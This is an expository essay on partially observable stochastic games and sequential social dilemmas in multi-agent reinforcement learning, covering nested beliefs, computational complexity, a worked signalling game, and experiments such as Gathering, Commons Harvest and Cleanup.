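# Partially observable stochastic games as a test of social cognition in AI agents

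## What a partially observable stochastic game is, and why it is used to study social behaviour

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG), sometimes also called a partially observable Markov game, is a mathematical model of several players acting in a shared world over many steps. Their combined actions change the state of the world, but each player sees only part of it and receives its own reward. Poker is an example, as is a market in which traders hide their orders. AI researchers build simulated worlds of this kind, put learning agents in them, and observe whether the agents help, exploit, mislead or adapt to one another.

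Researchers hope to use these games to learn about social cognition, the abilities used to understand, predict and influence others, such as inferring their goals, beliefs and likely actions. Theory of mind is a narrower term for representing what another agent believes, wants or intends, including beliefs that are false. An agent without theory of mind can behave exactly like one that is good at it, so a record of what agents did is not enough by itself to establish what they understood.

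### Learning among other learners

In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over one episode of play.

The simplest way to train several agents is to run the same algorithm separately for each one, treating the others as part of its environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this independent learning and explains the problem with it. For any one agent, the probability of each next state depends on what the others do, and their policies change as they train. Each agent therefore faces a changing environment even when the physical rules stay fixed. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent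 Learning*, list this among the main difficulties of the field. They also prefer the word "co-player" for any other agent in a game and keep "opponent" for games of pure conflict. The changing environment also makes such games useful for studying social behaviour, because much of what each agent has to adapt to is the behaviour of other agents.

### The definition

In the compact form that Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, use, a POSG is a tuple (N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Oᵢ}, {Rᵢ}, γ):

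- N is the number of players.
- S is the set of states. A state describes the whole world at one moment, including whatever no player can see.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to player i. One action from each player makes a joint action, a.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the players take joint action a in state s.
- Oᵢ(o | s) is the probability that player i receives observation o in state s. Some versions let it depend on the last joint action too, so that a player may see or miss what the others just did.
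- Rᵢ(s, a) is player i's own reward.
- γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γᵏ of its face value.

At each step, every player receives an observation and chooses an action with probability πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), where πᵢ is its policy and hᵢ is the history of its own observations and actions. The state then changes, each player receives a reward, and new observations arrive. The history matters because the current observation may leave out something that an earlier one contained. A memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation, is allowed but often does badly.

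Several better-known models are POSGs with something removed.

| Restriction on the POSG | What it becomes |
|---|---|
| One state and one step | Matrix game, such as the prisoner's dilemma |
| Every player sees the full state and all past actions | Markov game, or stochastic game |
| One player | Partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) |
| One player, who sees the full state | Markov decision process (MDP) |
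| All players have the same reward function | Decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) |
| Two players whose rewards always sum to zero | Zero-sum game |

The games that matter most for social behaviour lie outside the last two rows. Their players have mixed incentives, meaning that their rewards are neither fully shared nor fully opposed. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) notes that each player's return depends on everyone's policies, so when rewards diverge there may be no well-defined optimum. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. A game can have many Nash equilibria, with very different returns.

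The players in a partially observable stochastic game (POSG) don't need to have minds. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), for example, a turn-based POSG has two opposed players, one of which represents an uncertain environment.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A lone player in a POMDP tracks the hidden state with a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the possible states. The player updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each observation, and it contains all the useful information in the player's history.

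*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) illustrates this with the tiger game. A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 points and the other a tiger that takes away 100. Listening loses 1 point and lets the player hear a growl, which seems to come from the tiger's actual side 85% of the time. With one turn left, opening a door is worth the risk only if the player is at least 90% sure it hides the prize, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as the payoff from listening. The player is 85% sure after one growl and about 97% sure after two from the same side.

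Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi then add a second player. Whenever either player opens a door, the game places the tiger afresh, and each player hears the other's door creak with 90% accuracy. Two growls from the left now make it 97% likely that the tiger is on the left only if the other player opened no door in between. Whether the other player opened a door depends on how sure it was of the tiger's location, which depends on the growls it heard and on what it thought the first player was doing. To use its own evidence properly, the first player therefore needs a belief about the second player's belief, which is partly about the first player. Neither player's reward in this version depends directly on what the other does, so this regress can arise without a conflict of interest, as long as the players share a world that each only partly observes.

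Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's formal treatment is the interactive POMDP. It replaces the state s with a pair (s, mⱼ), where mⱼ is a model of the other player j, and the player's belief becomes a distribution over such pairs. Some models, which they call subintentional, predict j's actions without ascribing thought to j, for instance by using a fixed frequency for each action. Intentional models represent j as having beliefs and preferences and choosing rationally. Because j's beliefs can include models of the first player, intentional models can nest without end, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut them off at a chosen level. A level-0 belief covers only physical states and treats other players as noise. A level-1 belief covers physical states and level-0 models of the other player, and so on.

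An intentional model is about the closest this mathematics comes to theory of mind. A subintentional model may predict a given co-player just as well, which is one reason we need separate evidence that trained agents form beliefs about beliefs.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no player can directly read or rewrite another's model, which they describe as ruling out "mind control". A player can therefore inform or mislead a co-player only by changing something the co-player will observe. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) states that a player that plans well must simulate how its own actions may alter the other's belief.

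### Why exact solution is out of reach

Nested beliefs require a lot of computation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that if a player considers at most M models at each level, a belief nested l levels deep requires solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. With unlimited nesting, a player that modelled everything would have to model the other player's model of itself, and this self-reference leads to an impossibility result similar to the halting problem.

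Even with the regress stopped, the game is hard to solve because the number of possible plans grows so quickly with the game's length. A complete plan names an action for every sequence of observations that a player might receive. With two actions and two possible observations per step, a player has 128 plans for a three-step game, 32,768 for four steps and over two billion for five. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) tests a problem of this size, in which two transmitters share a channel and neither message gets through if both send at once. Listing every plan exhausted two gigabytes of memory after three steps. The paper's own algorithm, which discards plans that can never be better than the alternatives, reached four steps and kept only about 1% of the plans that a full listing would have produced. Memory has become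 much cheaper since 2004, but a sixth step would raise the number of plans to about nine billion billion.

A cleverer algorithm cannot get round this in the worst case, even when the players cooperate fully. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) studied the Dec-POMDP, in which all players want the same thing and can agree on their policies beforehand, for games with fewer steps than states. Under comparable limits, solving an MDP is P-complete, so an efficient algorithm exists. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which probably rules one out. Solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more players is NEXP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose answers may take exponential time even to write down and check. This certainly rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, and the worst cases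 most likely take doubly exponential time.

The proof depends on the players being unable to share information. It uses a huge grid and a set of tiles with rules about which may lie side by side. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each player. Each player names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's, and both lose a point if the two answers could not belong to one correct tiling. They can be sure of never losing a point only if their policies encode the same correct tiling of the whole grid. Deciding whether such policies exist therefore means deciding whether the grid can be tiled, a problem already known to be NEXP-complete.

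Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that letting the players communicate left the worst-case complexity unchanged for every class of problem the paper considered, although communication can improve how well the players do.

Despite the worst-case results, some games are easy to solve, and small ones may take only a few lines of algebra. But for the large simulated worlds that researchers use, nobody has the optimal policies to compare the agents with. A trained policy is whatever approximation the training happened to reach, so it would be a mistake to credit the agent with the reasoning that optimal play would require.

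### What each ingredient adds

When one player has seen something that another has not, the second player can treat the first's actions as evidence of what it saw. The first player can choose actions that make this evidence clearer, weaker or misleading. If every player sees the whole state, a player's behaviour can still reveal its policy, but the player has no private information about the state.

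When players' incentives are mixed, an agent may do better by informing a co-player at one moment and misleading it at the next. Players who share one reward gain nothing by misleading each other, and players in a two-player zero-sum game gain nothing by helping. Kim and Sycara give a way to detect conflicts between an agent's interest and the group's during training, by comparing the direction in which a small policy change raises the agent's own return with the direction that raises the group's average return. The interests conflict at a given point if these directions oppose each other (formally, if the inner product of the gradients is negative).

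In a matrix game, the experimenter labels one of the actions "cooperate", and an agent that picks it has cooperated. An agent in a simulated landscape receives pixels or a small window around its own position, and its actions are things like stepping forward or turning, none of which is labelled "cooperate". In Cleanup, one of the environments that Kim and Sycara use, agents earn reward only by collecting apples, and apples grow back only if somebody clears waste. Cooperation in such an environment is a pattern spread over many steps. In a sequential social dilemma like this one, whole policies, rather than single moves, cooperate or defect. This is more realistic than a matrix game, but an observer now has to decide what counts as cooperation and can get it wrong.

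### A signaller and a follower

The following two-move game has hidden information and mixed incentives but is small enough to solve by hand. A goal lies to the left or right with equal probability. Player 1 sees the goal and moves left or right. Player 2 sees only that move and then picks a side, earning 1 if the goal is there. Player 1 earns v for moving towards the goal, and also earns 1 if player 2 picks wrongly. In terms of the definition, the state is the goal's side and any move already made. Player 1 observes the goal's side before acting, and player 2 observes player 1's move.

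Call it a feint when player 1 moves away from the goal, and say that player 2 follows when it picks the side player 1 moved to. The rewards, with player 1's first, are then:

| | Player 2 follows | Player 2 picks the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 moves towards the goal | v, 1 | v + 1, 0 |
| Player 1 feints | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Let q be the probability that player 2 follows. Player 1 earns an average of v + (1 − q) by moving towards the goal and q by feinting, so the honest move is better when q is below (1 + v)/2.

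If v = 1.5, the threshold is 1.25. No probability can reach that, so player 1 does better by being honest whatever player 2 does. Player 2's best reply to honesty is to follow every time, so player 2 always finds the goal. Player 1 earns 1.5 and player 2 earns 1.

Now take v = 0.4, which lowers the threshold to 0.7. Suppose player 1 were honest more than half the time. Player 2 would do best to follow always, but against a player who always follows, a feint earns 1 and honesty only 0.4, so player 1 would switch to feinting. Suppose instead that it feinted more than half the time. Player 2 would do best to pick the opposite side always, and then honesty would earn 1.4 and a feint nothing, so player 1 would switch back. The only stable rate is exactly one half. Player 1 will keep mixing its moves only if both earn the same, which requires 1.4 − q = q, or q = 0.7. In equilibrium, then, player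 1 feints half the time, player 2 follows 70% of the time, and player 2 finds the goal only half the time, no better than if it had seen nothing. (This treats left and right alike. There are lopsided equilibria too, and in all of them player 2 is right half the time.)

Player 1 now earns 0.7 and player 2 earns 0.5, a total of 1.2. If player 1 were honest and player 2 trusted it, they would earn 0.4 and 1, a total of 1.4. Player 1's bonus for player 2's mistakes and player 2's reward for correct choices always add up to 1, so the total is 1 plus v for each honest move. The pair therefore does best when player 1 is honest, for any positive v. But when v is below 1, honesty is not in player 1's interest if player 2 trusts it. Kim and Sycara's test identifies this kind of conflict.

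When v, the reward for honesty, doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, player 2 changes its behaviour and follows 90% of the time. Player 1 still feints half the time, and stops feinting only once v passes 1. An experimenter who measured only honesty would wrongly conclude that the incentive had no effect over most of its range.

A worse problem is that a player that feints half the time, whichever side the goal is on, moves left and right at random. Its record of moves would look the same as that of a broken agent that never registered the goal and chose sides at random.

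Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's levels of reasoning fit this game well. A level-0 player 1 treats player 2 as noise and heads for the goal. A level-1 player 2 expects this and follows. With v = 0.4, a level-2 player 1 expects to be followed and feints, a level-3 player 2 expects the feint and picks the opposite side, and a level-4 player 1 moves honestly again. With v = 1.5, honesty is player 1's best choice at every level. Player 1 may therefore move honestly after no reasoning about player 2 or after a good deal of it.

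Learning agents need not climb this ladder. Suppose each player only adjusts its policy in whatever direction raises its own return. With v = 0.4, player 1 becomes more honest while player 2 follows less than 70% of the time, and less honest while player 2 follows more often than that. Player 2's rate of following rises while player 1 is honest more than half the time and falls otherwise. The two rates circle the equilibrium without settling there. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that such learners can fail to converge, and describes a remedy for games with two players and two actions, which is to learn slowly when winning and fast when losing. Without this remedy, whether an experimenter finds player 1 honest or deceptive might depend on when training stops.

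Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent, Alice, that is similar to this signaller. Alice knows which goal carries the reward, and a second agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching Alice. They trained Alice alone, without a model of Bob or any contact with Bob, to maximise its own reward plus β times the mutual information between its goal and its actions, which measures how much the actions reveal about the goal. A positive β rewards Alice for revealing the goal, and a negative β rewards it for hiding the goal. When Bob joined, it earned more with an Alice trained to reveal the goal and less with one trained to hide it. In the two-move game, the mutual information is one bit at v = 1.5 and zero at v = 0.4.

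An agent can conceal its goal from an observer, to the observer's disadvantage, without representing the observer at all. The researchers supplied the social reasoning when they chose the sign of β. In a POSG with mixed incentives, nobody adds such a term by hand, so any concealment has to come from the rewards and the co-players. Concealment is therefore more interesting when it appears in a POSG, but it still leaves open what the agent represents.

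Researchers hold four different views of what these games are useful for. Some use them to study the causes of cooperation and conflict, by changing the environment or the rewards, retraining the agents and comparing their behaviour. Others make the more ambitious claim that learning among other agents can itself produce social intelligence, because each agent's progress creates new problems for the rest. A third group would use the games mainly to test how agents treat unfamiliar partners, rather than the ones they trained with. Sceptics of all three views reply that behaviour can look social and still provide little evidence of social cognition.

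## The view that these games are experiments on what causes cooperation and conflict

On this view, a partially observable stochastic game works like a laboratory. An experimenter can run a simulated fishing village fifty times and change only the stock of fish, which nobody can do with a real village.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) set out this programme in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They studied what social effects appear when every agent follows a particular learning rule, whereas most earlier work on learning in such games was about what each agent should do. This approach does not require the agents to understand one another, because its claims are only about which conditions produce which behaviour.

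The agents also have to find their own strategies, whereas in older simulations of cooperation the modeller usually wrote them in advance. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) point out in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that a learning agent has to work out both which strategy to follow and how to carry it out. A simulation can therefore arrive at a solution that the modeller did not design.

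### The four payoffs of a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, individuals have a reason to act selfishly even though the group does worse if they all do. The simplest version has two players, who each cooperate or defect. Both receive R (reward) if they both cooperate and P (punishment) if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (temptation) and the cooperator S (sucker). Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma if four conditions hold:

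- R > P, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation is better than being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation is better than taking turns to exploit each other.
- T > R or P > S, or both, so there is some reason to defect.

The last condition covers two motives. Greed, T − R, is what a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating when the other player cooperates. Fear, P − S, is what a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating when the other player defects. If R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, the first three conditions hold, since 3 > 1, 3 > 0 and 6 > 4. Greed and fear are both 1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the type of dilemma in which both are positive. Two other well-known games each have only one of the motives.

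| Game | R | P | S | T | Fear (P − S) | Greed (T − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The conditions identify dilemmas but don't measure how severe they are. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) considers players who keep a share of their own rewards and give the rest to each other. It measures severity by the largest share they can keep that still removes the dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if each player keeps a share s, exploiting a cooperator brings 4s and cooperating with one brings 3, so cooperation is at least as good when s is no more than 0.75. Cooperating with a defector brings 4(1 − s) and defecting brings 1, which gives the same limit. The players can therefore keep three quarters of their rewards. The paper introduces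 a way to estimate this number by training agents, for larger games where nobody can work it out by hand.

### From moves to policies

In a simulated world whole policies cooperate or defect, so the four payoffs have to come from comparing policies. Leibo and colleagues obtain them as follows:

1. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks.
2. Set two thresholds. Policies that score below the lower one count as cooperation, and policies that score above the higher one count as defection. Those in between count as neither.
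3. Draw policies from the two sets and play them against each other: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each. The average returns are the estimates of R, P, S and T, which together make up the empirical payoff matrix.
4. Check the four conditions. If they hold from at least some starting states, the game and the two sets of policies together form a sequential social dilemma.

Whether a simulated world is a dilemma depends on which policies are counted as cooperating. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends the definition of a dilemma to players with unequal rewards by requiring its conditions to hold for each player separately.

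### Gathering and Wolfpack

Gathering puts two agents on a grid with some apples. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a delay that the experimenters set. Each agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam, and an agent hit twice by the beam leaves the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the other agent is gone.

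Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps under many combinations of apple delay and removal time. They measured how often the agents fired as a proportion of the time both were in play. Agents became more aggressive when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training, and any later change in the firing rate was almost always an increase.

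To estimate the payoffs, they took their cooperators from the versions with plentiful apples and short removals, and their defectors from the versions with scarce apples and long removals. Most of the versions that met the conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. The greed arises because an agent that removes its rival gets all the apples. The fear arises because two aggressive agents keep removing each other, which gives each some time alone, while an agent that never fires at an aggressive rival gets none.

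In Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) chase a third (the prey). When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance is rewarded, and the reward is larger if both are there. The experimenters varied this distance and the bonus for hunting together, and counted the wolves present at each capture. Raising either one led to more joint captures. Some pairs cooperated by meeting first and then hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Depending on the settings, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, a game of Chicken or a stag hunt.

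Both games thus contain prisoner's dilemmas, but when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Someone who saw only the payoff matrices would treat the prisoner's dilemmas in the two games as the same problem.

"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" found that agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, and it attributes this to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but to defect it must aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simple and hunting together takes coordination. A payoff matrix cannot represent this difference in difficulty, because it treats cooperation and defection as moves a player can choose without having to learn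 them.

The best argument for using simulated worlds here is that they have produced findings that matrix games did not. If they had only reproduced the findings of matrix games in a more realistic setting, matrix games would be preferable because they are simpler, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge.

### Schelling diagrams

With five players there are 32 combinations of cooperation and defection, and a payoff matrix becomes awkward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use a Schelling diagram instead, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It has two curves. Write C(k) for the payoff to a player who cooperates when k of the others do, and D(k) for the payoff to a player who defects in the same situation. In a game of N players, the conditions for a dilemma become:

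- C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone cooperating is better than everyone defecting.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): everyone cooperating is better than cooperating alone.
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both.

With two players, C(1), C(0), D(1) and D(0) are R, S, T and P. This version has no counterpart to the condition on taking turns, 2R > T + S.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used a simple example in a laboratory experiment. Four players each have 20 tokens to keep or put in a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each token in the pot therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If each player contributes everything or nothing, and k of the others contribute, a player who contributes earns C(k) = 8(k + 1) tokens and one who doesn't earns D(k) = 20 + 8k.

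| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Payoff for defecting | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |

A player always gets 12 more by defecting, so both fear and greed are present and the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Everyone then gets 20, but would have gotten 32 if everyone had contributed.

### Commons Harvest

Perolat and colleagues studied a resource that anyone can use but overuse destroys. In their game, now usually known as Commons Harvest, agents earn a reward of 1 per apple, and an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth on each step is 10% with more than four apples within two squares, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none, so a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. The agents also have a beam that removes any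 agent it hits from the game for 25 steps.

One agent's return says little about how such a group is doing, so the researchers introduced four measures. Here Rⁱ is agent i's return, N the number of agents and T the number of steps:

- Efficiency is the total reward per step, Σᵢ Rⁱ / T.
- Equality is 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rⁱ − Rʲ| / (2N Σᵢ Rⁱ). It equals 1 if all agents earn the same and 1/N if one agent earns everything.
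- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect rewards. It is low if they eat everything early.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, meaning not removed by a beam.

Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, agents wandered, ate the apples they found and learned not to use the beam, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at harvesting that they ran out of apples about halfway through each episode, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned to use the beam to remove one another, at first only when apples were very scarce. The measure of peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time.

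Several comparisons support a causal reading. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the collapse came from sharing the resource and not from an inability to learn restraint. With the beam disabled, groups harvested much less sustainably. When only one of twelve agents had a working beam, it guarded a territory, kept the apples there healthy and earned more reward than the others. On maps whose walls made areas easier to defend, rewards were less equal. On one of these maps, where one area was richer than the rest, the first agent to learn to keep others out stayed ahead permanently.

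Perolat and colleagues stress that the agents could not bargain or think about each other's thoughts, and conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource. The agents needed no theory of mind to produce territory and exclusion, which look like social achievements.

### Cleanup

Cleanup (also written Clean Up), which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires work, whereas Commons Harvest requires restraint. Five agents each earn a reward of 1 per apple, while waste builds up in a river away from the apples. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and beyond a certain point they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that point, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned the river. An agent does best by staying with the apples while others clean. Agents can also fine each other, which reduces the fining agent's reward by 1 and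 the target's by 50.

To draw the Schelling diagrams, the researchers restricted what some agents could do. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward to encourage cooperation. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. The diagrams showed that both games were social dilemmas, and ordinary self-interested learners did badly in both.

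Hughes and colleagues then changed the agents' rewards. If rᵢ is what agent i has recently earned, the agent receives

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others and the β term for earning more. The researchers call these simplified models of envy and guilt. With guilt, the agents solved Cleanup, and two of the five did most of the cleaning. Envy did not help in that game. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent was enough to sustain the apples by fining the others, though the fines wasted much of the gain.

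They also delayed the extra penalties, and the benefit vanished. This suggests that guilt and envy worked largely by making agents feel the later harms of selfishness immediately, so the finding is as much about learning as about motives. Kim and Sycara note that agents who specialise in cleaning in Cleanup collect few apples themselves, so a high total can hide an unfair division.

### Punishment and incentives

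More recent experiments test which kinds of punishment work. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compares direct punishment, where agents punish their own partners, with third-party punishment, where agents punish others for what they did to someone else. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. But groups with direct punishment alone earned significantly more in total. Punishing reduces the rewards of both sides, so the most cooperative group doesn't necessarily earn the most.

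Agents that are able to punish often still fail to cooperate. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) added a punishment action to standard learners in four sequential social dilemmas, and most of the learners failed to use it to establish cooperation. A fine usually lowers the punisher's own reward and benefits everyone, so each agent has an incentive to leave punishing to the others. In Commons Harvest, by contrast, removing a rival benefits the agent that does it. The paper's method first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt the punisher most, then punishes those actions in proportion to the predicted harm.

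The targeting mattered a great deal. In the Coin Game, one of the four games, two agents each earn 1 for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is its colour. The group earned 24.6 with the trained network and 0.01 with an untrained one. Another method rewarded agents for punishing, and they punished every action and never learned to collect coins. Deciding whom to punish is even harder with more than two players, so *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) uses only two-player games, where it is clear who defected.

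### What else decides the outcome

We can reasonably attribute the changes in behaviour in all these experiments to changes in conditions, but the same incentives can lead to different outcomes under different learning settings. In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. The usual theory of repeated games would predict the opposite, since patient players have more to lose if cooperation breaks down. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering, patience helped agents learn to fire because firing brings rewards only later. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less in both games.

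Even in the plain prisoner's dilemma, how often two learners cooperate depends on their learning rate and discount factor. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) shows one region of these settings with high cooperation, another with low cooperation, and a third where both players always defect.

The size of the payoffs also affects whether agents cooperate, even when the four conditions still hold. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) examines methods in which agents reward or penalise each other. One of these, MATE, uses tokens of a fixed value. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and T = 0, and tokens worth 1, an agent gets 1 for cooperating with a cooperator and −1 for exploiting it. Against a defector, either choice gives −2. If the original payoffs are multiplied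 by ten and the tokens stay the same, exploiting a cooperator gives −1 and cooperating with it gives −8. Against a defector, defecting gives −20 and cooperating gives −29, so defection is again the better choice whatever the other agent does. The paper's own method, in which agents exchange the differences between their rewards, kept cooperation going when rewards changed during training, but it depends on the agents reporting truthfully.

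The payoffs also change with the agents' skill, even when the map and rules stay the same. Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for Commons Harvest, comparing agents that use the beam with agents that do not. After 500 episodes, each extra agent that gave up the beam lowered everyone's return. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents had given it up, each additional one raised the returns of those still using the beam and lowered the returns of the rest.

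Deciding which agents to label cooperative is also difficult. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that cooperativeness is a matter of degree and that they had to impose thresholds. In Gathering, an agent counts as cooperative if it rarely fires, but an agent that has never learned to aim also rarely fires. In Commons Harvest, firing a very similar beam helped to save the apples, so a researcher who applied the Gathering measure there would have recorded the recovery of the commons as a rise in defection. Restricting what agents can do, as Hughes and colleagues did for their diagrams, avoids the thresholds, but the experimenter still decides what counts as cooperation.

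Leibo and colleagues also limited their claims. Their agents learn independently, without reasoning about each other's learning, and their policies are memoryless, so they cannot retaliate or return a favour once the evidence is out of view. The researchers say that their model covers only whatever part of cooperation arises "by habit" and not by deliberation. The results therefore leave open what agents with memory and foresight would do under the same conditions.

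They reply to the first difficulty that how hard a behaviour is to learn is itself a social variable. People in real dilemmas also have to learn how to cooperate while deciding whether to, and sometimes one option takes much more skill than the other. Standing aside in a narrow corridor and blocking it both take coordination. If so, the effect of network size is a finding about the two games, not a flaw in the method.

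I find this convincing for the comparison between Gathering and Wolfpack, but before an experiment of this kind can explain human behaviour, someone has to check that people find the same things difficult as the agents do. Aiming a beam, for example, is difficult for a small neural network that starts by moving at random but easy for anyone who has played a video game.

### Simulated groups and human groups

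One experiment comes close to such a check. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) first reported it, and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. In the experiment, 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five, with seven episodes of about two minutes in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and each player could see only their own contribution. People cleaned significantly more, and earned more, when identifiable.

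The researchers then trained 120 agents for each condition. An additional reward term for reputation penalised them for cleaning less than the group average and, about one-fifteenth as strongly, for cleaning more. The agents also cleaned and earned more when they were identifiable.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment's design made it likely. The researchers modelled anonymity by adding noise to the agents' information about who had cleaned, and the reputation reward depends on that information. An agent that cannot tell whether it is falling behind has little reason to catch up. The agents also needed the reputation reward to cooperate. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly found that a reputation system alone did not lead learners to cooperate, but could when combined with intrinsic rewards. The people in the experiment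 brought their own motives, and Hughes and colleagues do not claim that these necessarily included a concern for reputation.

How the groups shared the work is more informative, because the reward didn't specify it. A group can divide the river into territories or take turns cleaning. When they were identifiable, both people and agents took turns more and were less territorial, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. The pattern was much clearer among the agents. For turn-taking, the F ratio, which compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them, was 758 for agents and 29 for people.

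Hughes and colleagues think turn-taking won because it is easier to learn. A player who sees a cleaner walk back to the orchard can learn that it is time to go and clean, because the river will soon fill up again. Territories are hard to discover by accident, since five agents moving at random will almost never stay in five separate patches. People do not start by moving at random, but other video games may have given them a habit of exploring the whole map, which would also keep them from finding territories.

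If this is right, the same difference in difficulty shaped what people and agents did, and the reply about learning depends on that. The support is limited because the people and the agents played with different settings for apple growth, pollution and fines, although the researchers checked that both versions were social dilemmas. The researchers also proposed the explanation after seeing the result. A stronger test would be to make territories easier to discover, for instance by putting walls across the river, and see whether people and agents both switch to them.

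## The view that learning among other agents produces social intelligence

An agent alone in a fixed world eventually runs out of things to learn. This may not happen in a world with other learners, because when a co-player improves its policy, the policies that used to work against it may stop working. Perolat and colleagues saw a short series of such changes in Commons Harvest, where agents became so good at harvesting that the apples ran out, and then learned to drive one another away. A more ambitious view is that such a series could continue for a very long time and produce social skills that nobody programmed.

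### The social intelligence hypothesis

The idea comes from primatology. Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs in the 1960s, and Nicholas Humphrey, writing in 1976, argued that the complexity of group life drove the evolution of intelligence in primates. In Humphrey's version, an animal rises in its group by manipulating the others. This favours cleverer animals, which are also harder to manipulate, so later generations have to be cleverer still. The process continues until something else, such as a limit on brain size, stops it.

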